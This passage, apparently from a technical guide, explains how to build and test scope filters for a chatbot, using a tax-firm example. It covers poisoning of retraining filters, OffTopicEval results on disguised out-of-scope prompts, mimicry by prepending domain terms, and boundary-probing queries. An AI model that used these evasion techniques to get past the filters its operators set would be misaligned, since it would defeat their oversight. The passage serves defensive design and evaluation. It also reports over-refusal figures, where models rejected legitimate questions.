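Updating a network on new examples can make it forget old ones. Yang and colleagues checked this with 954 ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe. The updates changed the filter's F-measure on these prompts by no more than 0.004, leaving it at about 0.85. Updating all the parameters instead gave 0.80, with a similar catch rate on the new attacks. They also updated one filter on all ten attacks in sequence, and it caught every test prompt. But they tested each attack after its own updates, so the result is weak evidence of whether later updates made the filter forget it.

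The experiment used only jailbreaks that the distance score had correctly flagged. In live traffic, the score would also flag harmless prompts in unfamiliar wording, and a system that learned to block these prompts would get worse with each update. The design also has no way to correct missed jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that looks familiar never triggers an update.

### Attackers in the training data

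Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector. An attacker who knows that a filter retrains on live traffic can send requests meant to change it, which is called poisoning. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) works out how far poisoning can shift a simple filter that accepts inputs within a fixed radius of the average of its training data and then adds them to that data. The attacker sends inputs just inside the boundary, all on the same side, to move the accepted region towards an input that the filter currently rejects.

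If the filter keeps all its data, each new input has less influence than the one before. With n original examples, i attack inputs can move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. If the filter keeps only n examples, so that it can follow changes in normal traffic, the limit is i/n radii. For n = 10,000, moving the centre by five radii takes about 1.5 million inputs if the filter keeps all its data and 50,000 if it keeps only n examples.

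Both figures assume that the attacker sends all the new traffic. If the attacker controls only a share ν, ordinary inputs keep pulling the centre back, and its expected displacement never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν)

radii, however long the attack lasts. For a share of 5%, the limit is 0.053 radii. The formula assumes that the filter continues to accept the ordinary inputs. If the region moves so far that it excludes many of them, they stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore recommend tracking false rejects, and switching off updates and restoring a safe version when the rate gets too high. They prove that the displacement then stays close to the same limit.

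In a test on real web traffic, 20 kinds of attack lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, and the formula implied that an attacker would need to control between about 5% and 15% of the traffic. For one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, a simulated attacker failed when controlling 14% and succeeded with 16%.

The proof doesn't cover neural networks such as those of Piet and Yang and their colleagues, but the two safeguards are easy to apply elsewhere. The tax firm could limit how many training examples come from any one user, and hold back each day's requests until it has checked the updated filter's false-reject rate on known tax questions. The limit per user matters most for a small firm. If its chatbot gets 200 requests a day, 15% of the traffic is only 30 requests, which one person could easily send every day.

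## Describing the allowed class in words

The tax firm can also build a filter without collecting any examples, allowed or not. It writes a description, such as "questions about personal and small-business tax", and asks a language model whether each request fits. The model's first stage of training, called pretraining, used a vast collection of text that covered hockey as well as tax. This training takes the place of a sample of disallowed requests, so the model can usually reject a hockey question even though nobody supplied one as a negative example.

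The firm no longer has to choose its negative examples, but it also can't inspect them. The boundary depends on how the model interprets the description, so switching to a newer model can move the boundary even if the description stays the same.

### A scope, a model and a threshold

OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, a guide to one such filter, lists only three required settings: the model (GPT-5 in the example), a description of the scope and a confidence threshold. The example scope is customer support for an online shop, and it ends with "Topics include order status, returns, shipping, and product questions."

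For each request, the filter returns a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. It blocks the request only if the confidence reaches the threshold, which is 0.7 in the example. A request judged off-topic with a confidence of 0.6 therefore gets through. The filter allows requests when it is unsure, which is the opposite of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

A confidence of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean that 70% of such requests are off-topic. OpenAI gives no error rates for the filter, so the tax firm would have to label some of its own requests to find out what each threshold blocks. Some models have no threshold to set. According to Mozilla.ai's guide *gpt oss safeguard*, OpenAI's open model for judging text against a written policy gives a yes-or-no verdict instead of a calibrated probability. The software around it rejects the input if it can't find a verdict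 in the model's output.

OpenAI (2023) already described "topical guardrails" that identify off-topic questions. Their main advantage is that they are easy to change. To admit questions about a new tax credit, the firm adds a sentence to the description. Chua and colleagues' classifier also takes the scope as input, but they first had to train it on thousands of synthetic pairs to compare a request with a scope.

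The disadvantage of a filter that reads a policy is that it has to find the clauses that apply and reason about them for every request, as *LPG* (2026) points out. In the paper's measurements, filters that wrote out their reasoning were more than ten times slower than the alternatives. A firm that installs a filter to avoid paying to generate poems also has to pay for a second model to read every tax question.

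### Ten thousand words for everything else

Image filters can also use dictionary words to describe everything that is not allowed. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, NegLabel. It uses CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space, so that a photograph lies close to words that describe it. The builder supplies only the names of the allowed classes.

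NegLabel takes tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a database of English words, and keeps the 10,000 that are least similar to the allowed names. It then measures how much of an image's similarity goes to the allowed names:

S(x) = Σᵢ exp(cos(h, eᵢ)/τ) / [Σᵢ exp(cos(h, eᵢ)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(cos(h, nⱼ)/τ)]

Here h is the embedding of the image, eᵢ are the embeddings of the allowed names, nⱼ are those of the negative words, and τ is 0.01. The filter rejects images with low scores.

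Suppose the allowed classes are dogs and cats, and someone submits a photograph of a raccoon. The photograph's similarity is 0.25 to "dog" and 0.30 to "raccoon". If "raccoon" is among the negative words, the score is about 0.007, and the filter rejects the photograph. If "raccoon" is missing and the closest negative word has a similarity of 0.22, the score is about 0.95, and the filter probably accepts it.

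Jiang and colleagues tested NegLabel with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the allowed class and images from four other collections as negatives. The average AUROC was 0.942. At a threshold that passed 95% of the allowed images, NegLabel also passed 25% of the negatives, compared with 44% for a similar method that used only the names of the allowed classes. NegLabel's rate ranged from 2% for iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, to 44% for pictures of textures.

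Using many negative words makes it easier to tell allowed images from foreign ones. If an allowed image matches each negative word with a probability of 1% and a foreign image with a probability of 2%, the expected numbers of matches with 100 words are 1 and 2, and chance can easily reverse that order. With 10,000 words, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of only about 10 and 14 if the matches are independent.

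In practice, adding more words helps only up to a point. The share of foreign images admitted fell from 36% with 1,000 words to 25% with 10,000, then rose to 32% with 50,000. The method adds the most distant words first, so a longer list includes more words that also match allowed images. When 10,000 words were picked at random instead, the share was 35%.

Leaving out words close to the allowed names removes the words that would describe the most confusable outsiders. When the allowed class was 100 ImageNet classes and the outsiders came from ten others, NegLabel admitted 40% of the outsiders. *NegAS* (2026), which adapts the idea to object detection, has a language model propose the negative words instead. Those words could be closer to the allowed names, but the list then depends on what the model tends to write.

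### Twenty-one assistants and 3,351 exam questions

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models keep to a written scope. Its system prompts set up 21 assistants with narrow jobs. BankHelper, for example, may explain how to check a balance or activate a card but must refuse everything else. With no separate filter, each model had to decide whether a question was in scope and, if so, answer it.

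Lei and colleagues acknowledge that testing every possible out-of-scope question is infeasible, so they took 3,351 from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. For each assistant, they also made a version of every question disguised as part of the assistant's job. ChatGPT wrote 50 allowed questions per assistant, and three people checked them.

The table shows the English results. The first six models have open weights, and the last six are closed.

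| Model | Allowed questions accepted | Plain out-of-scope questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.1% | 83.7% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
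| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

Qwen-3 235B refuses nearly all off-topic questions when they are asked plainly, but answers 71% of the same questions when they are disguised. Mistral 24B resists disguised questions much better, but refuses more than a quarter of legitimate ones. Few businesses would consider the two models interchangeable, yet their combined scores on the benchmark are close, at 80 for Mistral and 78 for Qwen. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average refusal rate.

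Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at least 95% of both kinds and accepted about the same share of allowed questions. A written scope can therefore work well with a strong enough model. But Lei and colleagues got a Claude Opus model and ChatGPT-5 to answer an out-of-scope coding question by altering the question further. They did not publish the method. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published OffTopicEval scores for models released in 2026.

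The strangest result came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused ten times as many disguised questions as plain ones. Both versions ask for the same information, so the model must have been reacting to the disguise rather than the subject.

The test's out-of-scope questions are all short exam questions, so it doesn't cover requests for poems or Python scripts. A small model screened each question against the scope of one randomly chosen assistant, but the test then used every question for all 21 assistants. MMLU includes clinical knowledge and nutrition, and some of the assistants help patients, so a few of the "out-of-scope" questions may be in scope for them. That could explain a failure rate of a few per cent, but not one of 71%.

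Results also depend on the language. Qwen-3 235B refused 62% of the disguised questions in Hindi, about twice the English rate, and still accepted 98% of the allowed ones. Mistral refused 97% of the disguised questions in Hindi but accepted only 49% of the allowed ones.

In tests by Lei and colleagues, reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, had opposite effects on different Qwen-3 models. It lowered the refusal rate for disguised out-of-scope questions from 46% to 6% for the 8B model and from 17% to 4% for the 32B model, but raised it from 9% to 49% for the 4B model and from 24% to 93% for the 30B model. The difference may come from how the models were trained, because the 4B and 30B reasoning models are separate releases, while the 8B and 32B models are the same model with reasoning switched on or off. Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models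 more likely to accept out-of-scope questions, but their averages for the Qwen-3 family combine these opposite results.

### Saying that everything else is forbidden

In another experiment, Lei and colleagues added the eight parts of each system prompt one at a time. The table shows how many out-of-scope questions three models refused as the prompt grew.

| System prompt includes everything up to | Llama-3.3 70B, plain | Qwen-3 30B, plain | Mistral 24B, disguised |
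|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 18% | 30% | 7% |
| Permitted behaviour | 20% | 35% | 23% |
| Forbidden behaviour | 33% | 44% | 31% |
| Rules against manipulation | 73% | 65% | 72% |
| Full prompt | 71% | 82% | 77% |

Listing what the assistant may do had almost no effect on Llama. Language models answer by default, so a list of permitted topics works as an allowlist only if the prompt also instructs the model to refuse everything else. The rules against manipulation, which require the assistant to stay strictly within its scope and ignore off-topic requests, had the largest effect. The longer prompt also lowered Mistral's acceptance rate for legitimate questions from 91% to 72%.

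A model that both filters and answers requests can also become less strict during a conversation. After Llama-3.3 70B, acting as a human-resources assistant, answered one disguised out-of-scope question, its refusal rate for plain ones later in the conversation fell from 99.6% to 53%. A separate filter that checks each request on its own would avoid this problem, but it could misclassify a follow-up such as "And for last year?"

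### Two reminders

Lei and colleagues tried two remedies, both of which add an instruction after the user's question. One tells the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and decide whether to respond. The other tells it to rewrite the question in its shortest form before deciding.

| Model | Allowed accepted: no remedy | Allowed accepted: system prompt reminder | Allowed accepted: rewriting | Disguised refused: no remedy | Disguised refused: system prompt reminder | Disguised refused: rewriting |
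|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 91.4% | 4.2% | 85.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6% | 86.2% | 88.6% | 24.0% | 96.8% | 73.3% |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.1% | 84.4% | 90.8% | 27.8% | 80.0% | 75.1% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 79.7% | 76.3% | 76.4% | 99.3% | 89.4% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7% | 37.1% | 92.7% | 18.2% | 69.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
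| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 56.6% | 81.9% | 37.3% | 93.8% | 70.6% |

The reminder turned Llama from one of the worst models into a fairly good filter, with almost no loss of legitimate questions. But with the reminder, Gemma rejected nearly two-thirds of the legitimate questions and Gemini Flash-Lite rejected more than two-fifths. In Hindi, the reminder cut Mistral's acceptance of allowed questions from 67% to 19%. A firm would have to test the reminder on its own model, in every language its customers use.

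Both remedies also require the model to write "Yes" or "No" first. The experiment didn't test that requirement on its own, so part of the gain may come from making an explicit decision. If so, a separate filter that only gives a verdict would already have some of the benefit.

Fine-tuning was less successful. Qwen-3 4B refused 60% of plain out-of-scope questions before fine-tuning, but only 3% after training on 2,000 questions, half of them out-of-scope, from ten other scopes.

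The model may still contain the information needed to refuse. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activations still carry a sign that a request is out of scope even when an attack has persuaded the model to answer. *Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested older open models that read images as well as text. In one test, these models refused at most 3% of out-of-scope requests when given a written scope. Training a small network to adjust the activations raised the rate to about 95% on one of the models, but the training used 200 out-of-scope examples, so the builder was again sampling negatives.

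### Scopes that pretraining does not cover

Unlike tax, a firm's own product may be unfamiliar to a model. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on policies that differ in how much pretraining can help. Each model read a conversation between a user and a chatbot, along with a policy of 16 to 33 rules on average, and had to list exactly the rules the conversation broke. At the first of three levels, the rules were independent. The second level added exceptions and conditions. The third kept this structure but expressed the rules in invented concepts that the policy defined.

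The table shows how often each model found exactly the right set of rules.

| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

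An exact match requires getting all 16 rules right, which is a much stricter standard than a single decision about scope. If errors were independent, an exact-match rate of 54% would require about 96% accuracy on each rule.

When GPT-5.5 judged one rule at a time, exceptions did not lower its score, but the invented concepts at the third level cut it from 51.5% to 12.1%. The policies were only slightly longer, so the unfamiliar concepts probably caused most of the drop. This supports the view that a written description works largely by referring to concepts the model already knows. It may also help explain why, when Lakara and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with a written prompt on questions about JPMorgan's cash-management product, it did barely better than a filter that admits everything.

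*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether a model is applying the policy or its own assumptions. It shows the model the same image under two policies that require opposite verdicts, and gives credit only if both verdicts are right. The tax firm could submit the same bookkeeping question under two scopes, one that includes bookkeeping and one that excludes it. If the verdict stays the same, the filter is ignoring at least that part of the description.

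### Vague scopes and borderline requests

Even a model that interprets every word correctly can't apply a limit that the firm hasn't specified. "Questions about tax" doesn't specify whether the chatbot should write a school essay on the history of income tax, which is on the right subject but isn't the job the firm had in mind. Nor does it specify whether the chatbot should work out 22% of 3,480, which could be part of a tax return or of anything else.

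Borderline requests can matter more than distant ones. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a clinical research platform's assistant, which should answer only questions about configuration and documentation. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, a correct answer could still breach regulations or professional rules. The request comes from the same users and uses the same vocabulary as allowed requests, so a description such as "help with our clinical platform" might well admit it.

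OffTopicEval provides little evidence about unclear cases. Lei and colleagues kept an allowed question only if all three annotators agreed that it was in scope, and replaced the others, so an acceptance rate of 99% applies to clear cases. For the out-of-scope set, they told the screening model to label ambiguous questions as out-of-scope.

Disagreement among people also limits how accurate a filter can appear. If 5% of the tax firm's requests are so ambiguous that employees would label them effectively at random, even an ideal filter will disagree with any one employee on about 2.5% of all requests. Making the filter stricter doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the related task of refusing harmful requests, *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless borderline ones more often (rank correlation 0.84).

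The firm can reduce the ambiguity by writing a rule for each kind of borderline request it finds, as Uber's engineers did when they reworded their allowlist after reviewing its mistakes. Such rules soon need exceptions. For example, bookkeeping might be out of scope unless the user asks which records to keep for an audit. In the SafePyramid results, exceptions lowered the scores of models that read the whole policy at once. Judging each rule separately restored the scores but required many more model calls.

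When a request remains unclear, the framework for regulated software suggests redirecting the user instead of refusing. The chatbot could ask, "Is this for your tax return?" A customer who wants 22% of 3,480 for a tax return can say yes, but so can someone who wants it for another purpose.

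## How adversaries reach the regions nobody sampled

An adversary here is anyone who picks inputs because the filter will admit them, such as a customer who falsely says that a calculation is for a tax return. A filter with a tiny error rate on ordinary traffic can still fail almost every time against an adversary.

### Random errors and sought-out errors

Let A be the set of inputs that the filter admits, and let q(x) again be the density of requests from outside the allowed class. The share of them that the filter admits is

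F = ∫ q(x) dx, taken over A

A test measures F, the fraction of disallowed requests that the filter accepts, only for the distribution q that the test's negatives were sampled from. An adversary can choose a different q. If the accepted set A contains even one disallowed request, the adversary can send that request every time, which raises F to 1.

Suppose the tax firm's filter admits one in 10,000 off-topic requests. If people send 1,000 ordinary off-topic requests a day, the firm pays to answer about one of them every ten days. Someone who keeps trying different requests at random has a 63% chance of getting one through within 10,000 attempts and a 95% chance within 30,000. That person can then reuse the wording or post it online. If the wording works with any question attached, anyone who has seen it can get past the filter.

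*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) defines a worst-case AUROC that lets the adversary change each test outlier slightly, then averages over the outliers. It uses an average because, if the adversary could pick the worst of all the test outliers, a single one with high confidence would bring the score close to zero. The averaged score is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't measure the failure rate against someone who also picks the starting image.

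More test samples help only a little, because they can't show that a region contains no false accepts. The stronger defences prove a property of every input in a region.

### Confidence far from the data

Most modern image classifiers use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks become arbitrarily confident as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction. The argument has four steps:

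1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each one, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. An input that moves outwards from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. From there on, the gap between the highest class score and the others grows in proportion to distance, unless two classes have identical slopes.
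4. Softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 1.

With two classes and a gap of g between their scores, the winning class gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−g)). A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't catch these inputs, because their confidence is high. Dividing all the scores by a constant before applying softmax doesn't help either, because the gap still grows without limit.

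If the tax firm's filter sorted questions into income tax and payroll tax and rejected only those it classified with low confidence, it would admit almost any input far enough from its training data, because its confidence is high there. A two-class filter trained on tax questions and negative examples also has high confidence far from its data, but it may classify those inputs as negatives and reject them.

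The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. It also doesn't apply directly to text embeddings scaled to length 1. It matters more for unbounded measurements, such as counts of network connections.

Networks built from Gaussian similarities to training examples don't have this problem. All of their class scores fade to zero with distance, so the classes end up with equal probabilities. But these networks are less powerful, and Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, found a way to get the same behaviour from an ordinary ReLU classifier. They combine its output with two density estimates:

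probability of class y = [p(x) f_y(x) + λ q(x)/M] / [p(x) + λ q(x)]

Here f_y(x) is the network's own probability for class y, M is the number of classes, p and q are the estimated densities of allowed images and outliers, and λ is the weight of the outliers, set to 1. Where q is much larger than p, every class gets a probability of about 1/M, whatever the network computes.

Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. During training, Meinke and Hein keep every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest Gaussian for allowed inputs, so q exceeds p far from the data in every direction. For example, suppose allowed inputs and outliers both follow normal distributions with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for allowed inputs and 2 for outliers. At x = 5, p/q is about 0.00017, so with ten classes no class can get a probability above 10.02%. If the outliers were instead spread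 uniformly over a fixed interval, q would be zero outside that interval and could not exceed p there.

They also derived an upper limit on their model's confidence within a ball around a chosen point. To test other detectors, they took 200 images of random noise and found the largest ball around each in which their model's confidence is provably at most 1.1/M. They then searched these balls for images that the other detectors would accept.

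The classifier trained with outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 separated plain noise from allowed images with an AUROC of 0.988, but its AUROC fell to 0.000 on the worst images in the balls. On all five datasets, every ball contained an image to which this method assigned higher confidence than it did to the typical allowed image. The new model had no such failures, and its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network.

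Meinke and colleagues later found a simpler remedy, which uses a two-class network. Its final score for "allowed" is

g(x) = b − Σ w_j h_j(x), with every w_j > 0

The h_j are the outputs of the last ReLU layer, so they are never negative and g can never exceed b. As an input moves away from the data, g falls without limit as long as at least one h_j keeps growing, a condition that held wherever they checked. The network still assigns near-certain probabilities far from the data, but always to the input being an outlier. The tax firm could build this constraint into its own filter with little extra work.

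### Small changes to known negatives

An adversary can also start with an input that the filter rejects and change it slightly. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) tested two detectors with CIFAR-10 as the allowed class. One was ODIN, which rescales a classifier's scores and makes a small adjustment to the image before measuring confidence. The other was a classifier trained to give every class equal probability when the input is a synthetic outlier.

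Both detectors did fairly well on unmodified images. ODIN caught more than 78% of the outliers in every collection, and the second detector caught 83.5% of the ImageNet pictures. The table shows the share of outliers each detector admitted after the researchers changed every pixel value by at most 8 or 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The thresholds passed 95% of the allowed images.

| Starting images | ODIN, 8 steps | ODIN, 16 steps | Second detector, 8 steps | Second detector, 16 steps |
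|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69% | 97% | 46% | 48% |
| Photographs from the internet | 82% | 99% | 43% | 45% |
| Handwritten digits | 73% | 99.8% | 5% | 5% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4% | 21% | 22% |

ODIN's good result on noise depends on the network, since it missed nearly all the modified noise with a different one. The second detector looks stronger, but Sehwag and colleagues suspect that its gradients, which guide the search for a successful change, were uninformative. If so, some of its numbers are low only because the search failed.

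Such small changes work because images have many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose each value is between 0 and 1, and a score adds them all up with weights of +1 or −1. If every value changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.55. If every value changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 30.7. A test with random noise would therefore greatly underestimate what an adversary can do.

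Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains the network on examples altered by whichever small change most increases its loss. But protecting the allowed images doesn't protect the space around the outliers. In a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, changes to CIFAR-10 images produced the adversary's chosen class 22.9% of the time, while changes of the same size to random noise did so 87.9% of the time.

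Sehwag and colleagues then added outliers to the adversarial training as a separate background class. Adding only 5,000 ImageNet pictures cut the success rate of attacks that used modified ImageNet pictures from 44.9% to 7.4%. The protection extended to some collections absent from training. Hein and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar method, ACET, which finds the point near each training outlier where the network is most confident and lowers its confidence there.

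Such results show only that a particular search found no error. Meinke and colleagues tested ACET and another published defence, ATOM, with better searches and found both much less robust than an earlier evaluation had reported.

### Certificates for a neighbourhood

A certificate is a proof that no change to an outlier within a stated limit can raise the network's confidence on it above a stated value. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, obtained certificates with interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each part of the network can take.

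Suppose an input consists of x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and an adversary can change each by up to 0.1. One unit of the network computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1. Its highest possible value is 2(0.6) − 3(0.1) + 1 = 1.9, and its lowest is 2(0.4) − 3(0.3) + 1 = 0.9. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both ends gives valid limits for the next layer. Repeating this through all the layers gives an upper limit on the confidence and takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

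The limits are always valid but can be loose, because the method treats related values as independent. If two units both equal x₁, their difference is always zero. But the method uses only each unit's range, 0.4 to 0.6, so it puts the difference between −0.2 and 0.2. This looseness builds up from layer to layer, and in a deep network the final limit can become useless.

Bitterwolf and his co-authors therefore used a method called GOOD to train fairly shallow networks to keep the upper limit on confidence low around outliers. Some of the training outliers showed CIFAR-10 objects, and forcing low confidence around those also lowered it for allowed images. One version, GOOD-80, avoids much of this by applying the worst-case limit only to the 80% of outliers in each batch for which it is easiest to satisfy.

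Certified AUROC is the AUROC calculated with each outlier's confidence set to its proven upper limit. The true worst-case AUROC lies between this value and the lowest AUROC found by search. In the table, CIFAR-10 is the allowed class, CIFAR-100 provides the outliers, and each pixel value can change by up to 0.01, or about 2.5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Method | Accuracy on allowed classes | AUROC, unmodified | AUROC after search | Certified AUROC |
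|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| ACET | 89.3% | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| GOOD-80 | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| GOOD-100 | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

A method with a certified AUROC of zero may still withstand attacks, but it has no proven robustness. ACET may well be more robust than GOOD here, but nobody can rule out that a better search would find images that fool it. The training that gives GOOD-100 the strongest guarantee also makes it perform by far the worst on unmodified images. The guarantees are much stronger when the allowed and disallowed images look very different. With house numbers as the allowed class, GOOD-100 reached a certified AUROC of 0.973 against CIFAR-100, even with changes three times as large.

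Meinke and colleagues removed most of the cost by splitting the work between two networks. A small certified network estimates s(x), the probability that the input is allowed at all. A large ordinary network estimates f_y(x), the probability of each of the K known classes. The combined probability is

s(x) f_y(x) + (1 − s(x))/K

Even if an adversary completely fools the large network, none of the K classes can get more than s(x) + (1 − s(x))/K. With nine classes and a proven limit of 0.1 on s(x), that maximum is 0.2.

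They called the method ProoD and tested it on ImageNet photographs of nine types of animal, again with changes of up to 0.01. Its accuracy was 97.3%, against 97.1% for outlier exposure.

| Outliers | Outlier exposure, unmodified | Outlier exposure, after search | ProoD, unmodified | ProoD, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.969 | 0.002 | 0.969 | 0.575 |
| Aircraft | 0.997 | 0.004 | 0.998 | 0.674 |
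| Cars | 0.999 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.657 |

Adding the certificate barely reduces performance here because the large network handles the unmodified outliers. This requires several known classes, since with K = 1 the combined probability is always 1, so the tax firm would have to use the small network alone. In this experiment, the small network had a certified AUROC of 0.768 on flowers, but its AUROC on unmodified flowers was only 0.815. The firm could also require each request to pass an ordinary two-class filter. The certificate would still hold, but a legitimate request would be rejected if either filter rejected it.

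A filter with a good certified AUROC may still be unusable. Suppose an adversary can raise every outlier's confidence to 0.6, and two-thirds of the allowed images score higher than that. The worst-case AUROC is 0.67. But a threshold that passes 95% of the allowed images must lie below 0.6, so it also admits every modified outlier. Meinke and colleagues report knowing of no method that could prove a useful limit on the share of outliers admitted at such a threshold.

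Certified defences are also proven to withstand only small changes to an input. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) notes that they still could not compete with adversarially trained defences at the common limit, which allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255.

Certificates for images cover small changes to pixels, and they do not carry over to changes of meaning in text. A picture of a flower still shows a flower after every pixel changes by 1%, so a filter should give both versions the same verdict. Text has no comparable measure of distance. "Can I deduct my desk?" and "Can I dust my desk?" differ by a few letters, but only the first is about tax. Two requests for the same poem may have no words in common. A ball large enough to contain both requests would probably contain many tax questions too, so a filter proven to reject everything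 in the ball would also reject customers who ask those questions.

### Mimicry inside the accepted region

Even if a filter rejects inputs far from the data and around known negatives, an adversary can still target the region it accepts. In mimicry, the adversary makes a disallowed input look like an allowed one. The term comes from intrusion detection, where some systems raise an alarm when a sequence of events on a computer is unusual. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) describes work from 2002, including a paper by Wagner and Soto, that fooled real systems by modifying attacks to resemble normal behaviour.

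A filter's verdict on an input x depends only on the features φ(x) it computes. If a disguised request x′ has the same features as a tax question x, so that φ(x′) = φ(x), the filter must give both the same verdict, even after training on x′ as a negative. If 100 customers and five adversaries send requests with those features in a day, the filter must either admit all 105 or block all 105.

If the features of disguised requests follow the same distribution as those of tax questions, the density ratio between the two is 1 everywhere and the AUROC is 0.5. A filter that passes 95% of tax questions then also passes 95% of the disguised requests, wherever the builder puts the boundary. Training on more negative examples helps only where the features of the two groups still differ.

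Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi measured a crude form of mimicry in their January 2026 workshop paper, *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*. Their allowed class was 86 questions about Japanese export controls, and they trained two kinds of filter on text embeddings. One was a support vector machine with a flat boundary between the allowed questions and 86 off-topic ones. The other accepted a request if its embedding was similar enough to the average embedding of the allowed questions.

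They then put one to five randomly chosen export-control terms in front of 336 off-topic queries. The table shows the share each filter still refused.

| Text encoder | Flat boundary, one term | Flat boundary, five terms | Average, one term | Average, five terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 version of BGE | 98% | 51% | 99% | 100% |
| Multilingual E5 | 98% | 68% | 55% | 9% |
| BGE-M3 | 97% | 70% | 71% | 29% |
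| Japanese BERT | 96% | 64% | 71% | 58% |
| Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 89% | 57% | 78% | 20% |

Each added term pulls the embedding towards the allowed questions, and many queries eventually cross the flat boundary. Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the filter based on the average is more robust, because extra terms dilute a query and move it away from the tight cluster of genuine questions, but this is true only with the first encoder. With the other four, that filter did worse than the flat boundary.

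The perfect score is hard to interpret because Rzepka and his co-authors don't report how many new export-control questions the filters wrongly refused. A filter that refused everything would also score 100%. The terms were also chosen at random, and an adversary who picked the most effective ones would do at least as well.

The researchers suggest adding such queries to the training negatives. This should help, because a list of technical terms followed by an unrelated question still reads differently from a real export-control question, and a good encoder can represent the difference. The disguised requests in OffTopicEval are harder to spot, but the two best models refused nearly all of them, so a strong enough model could still detect the difference.

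When a disguised request has the same features as an allowed one, the builder needs new information, and the reply is one source. If the adversary wants a poem, the reply still has to contain a poem. The disguise also limits what the adversary can get. Someone who wants a Python script can ask for one that adds up deductible expenses, but that script may do little else.

### Search by repeated queries

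An adversary who doesn't know where the boundary is can learn about it by sending requests and seeing which get through. Nelson and colleagues asked how many queries this takes. In their model, the adversary has an ideal input that the filter rejects, such as a particular spam message, and one input that it accepts. The adversary wants an accepted input whose distance from the ideal one is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible.

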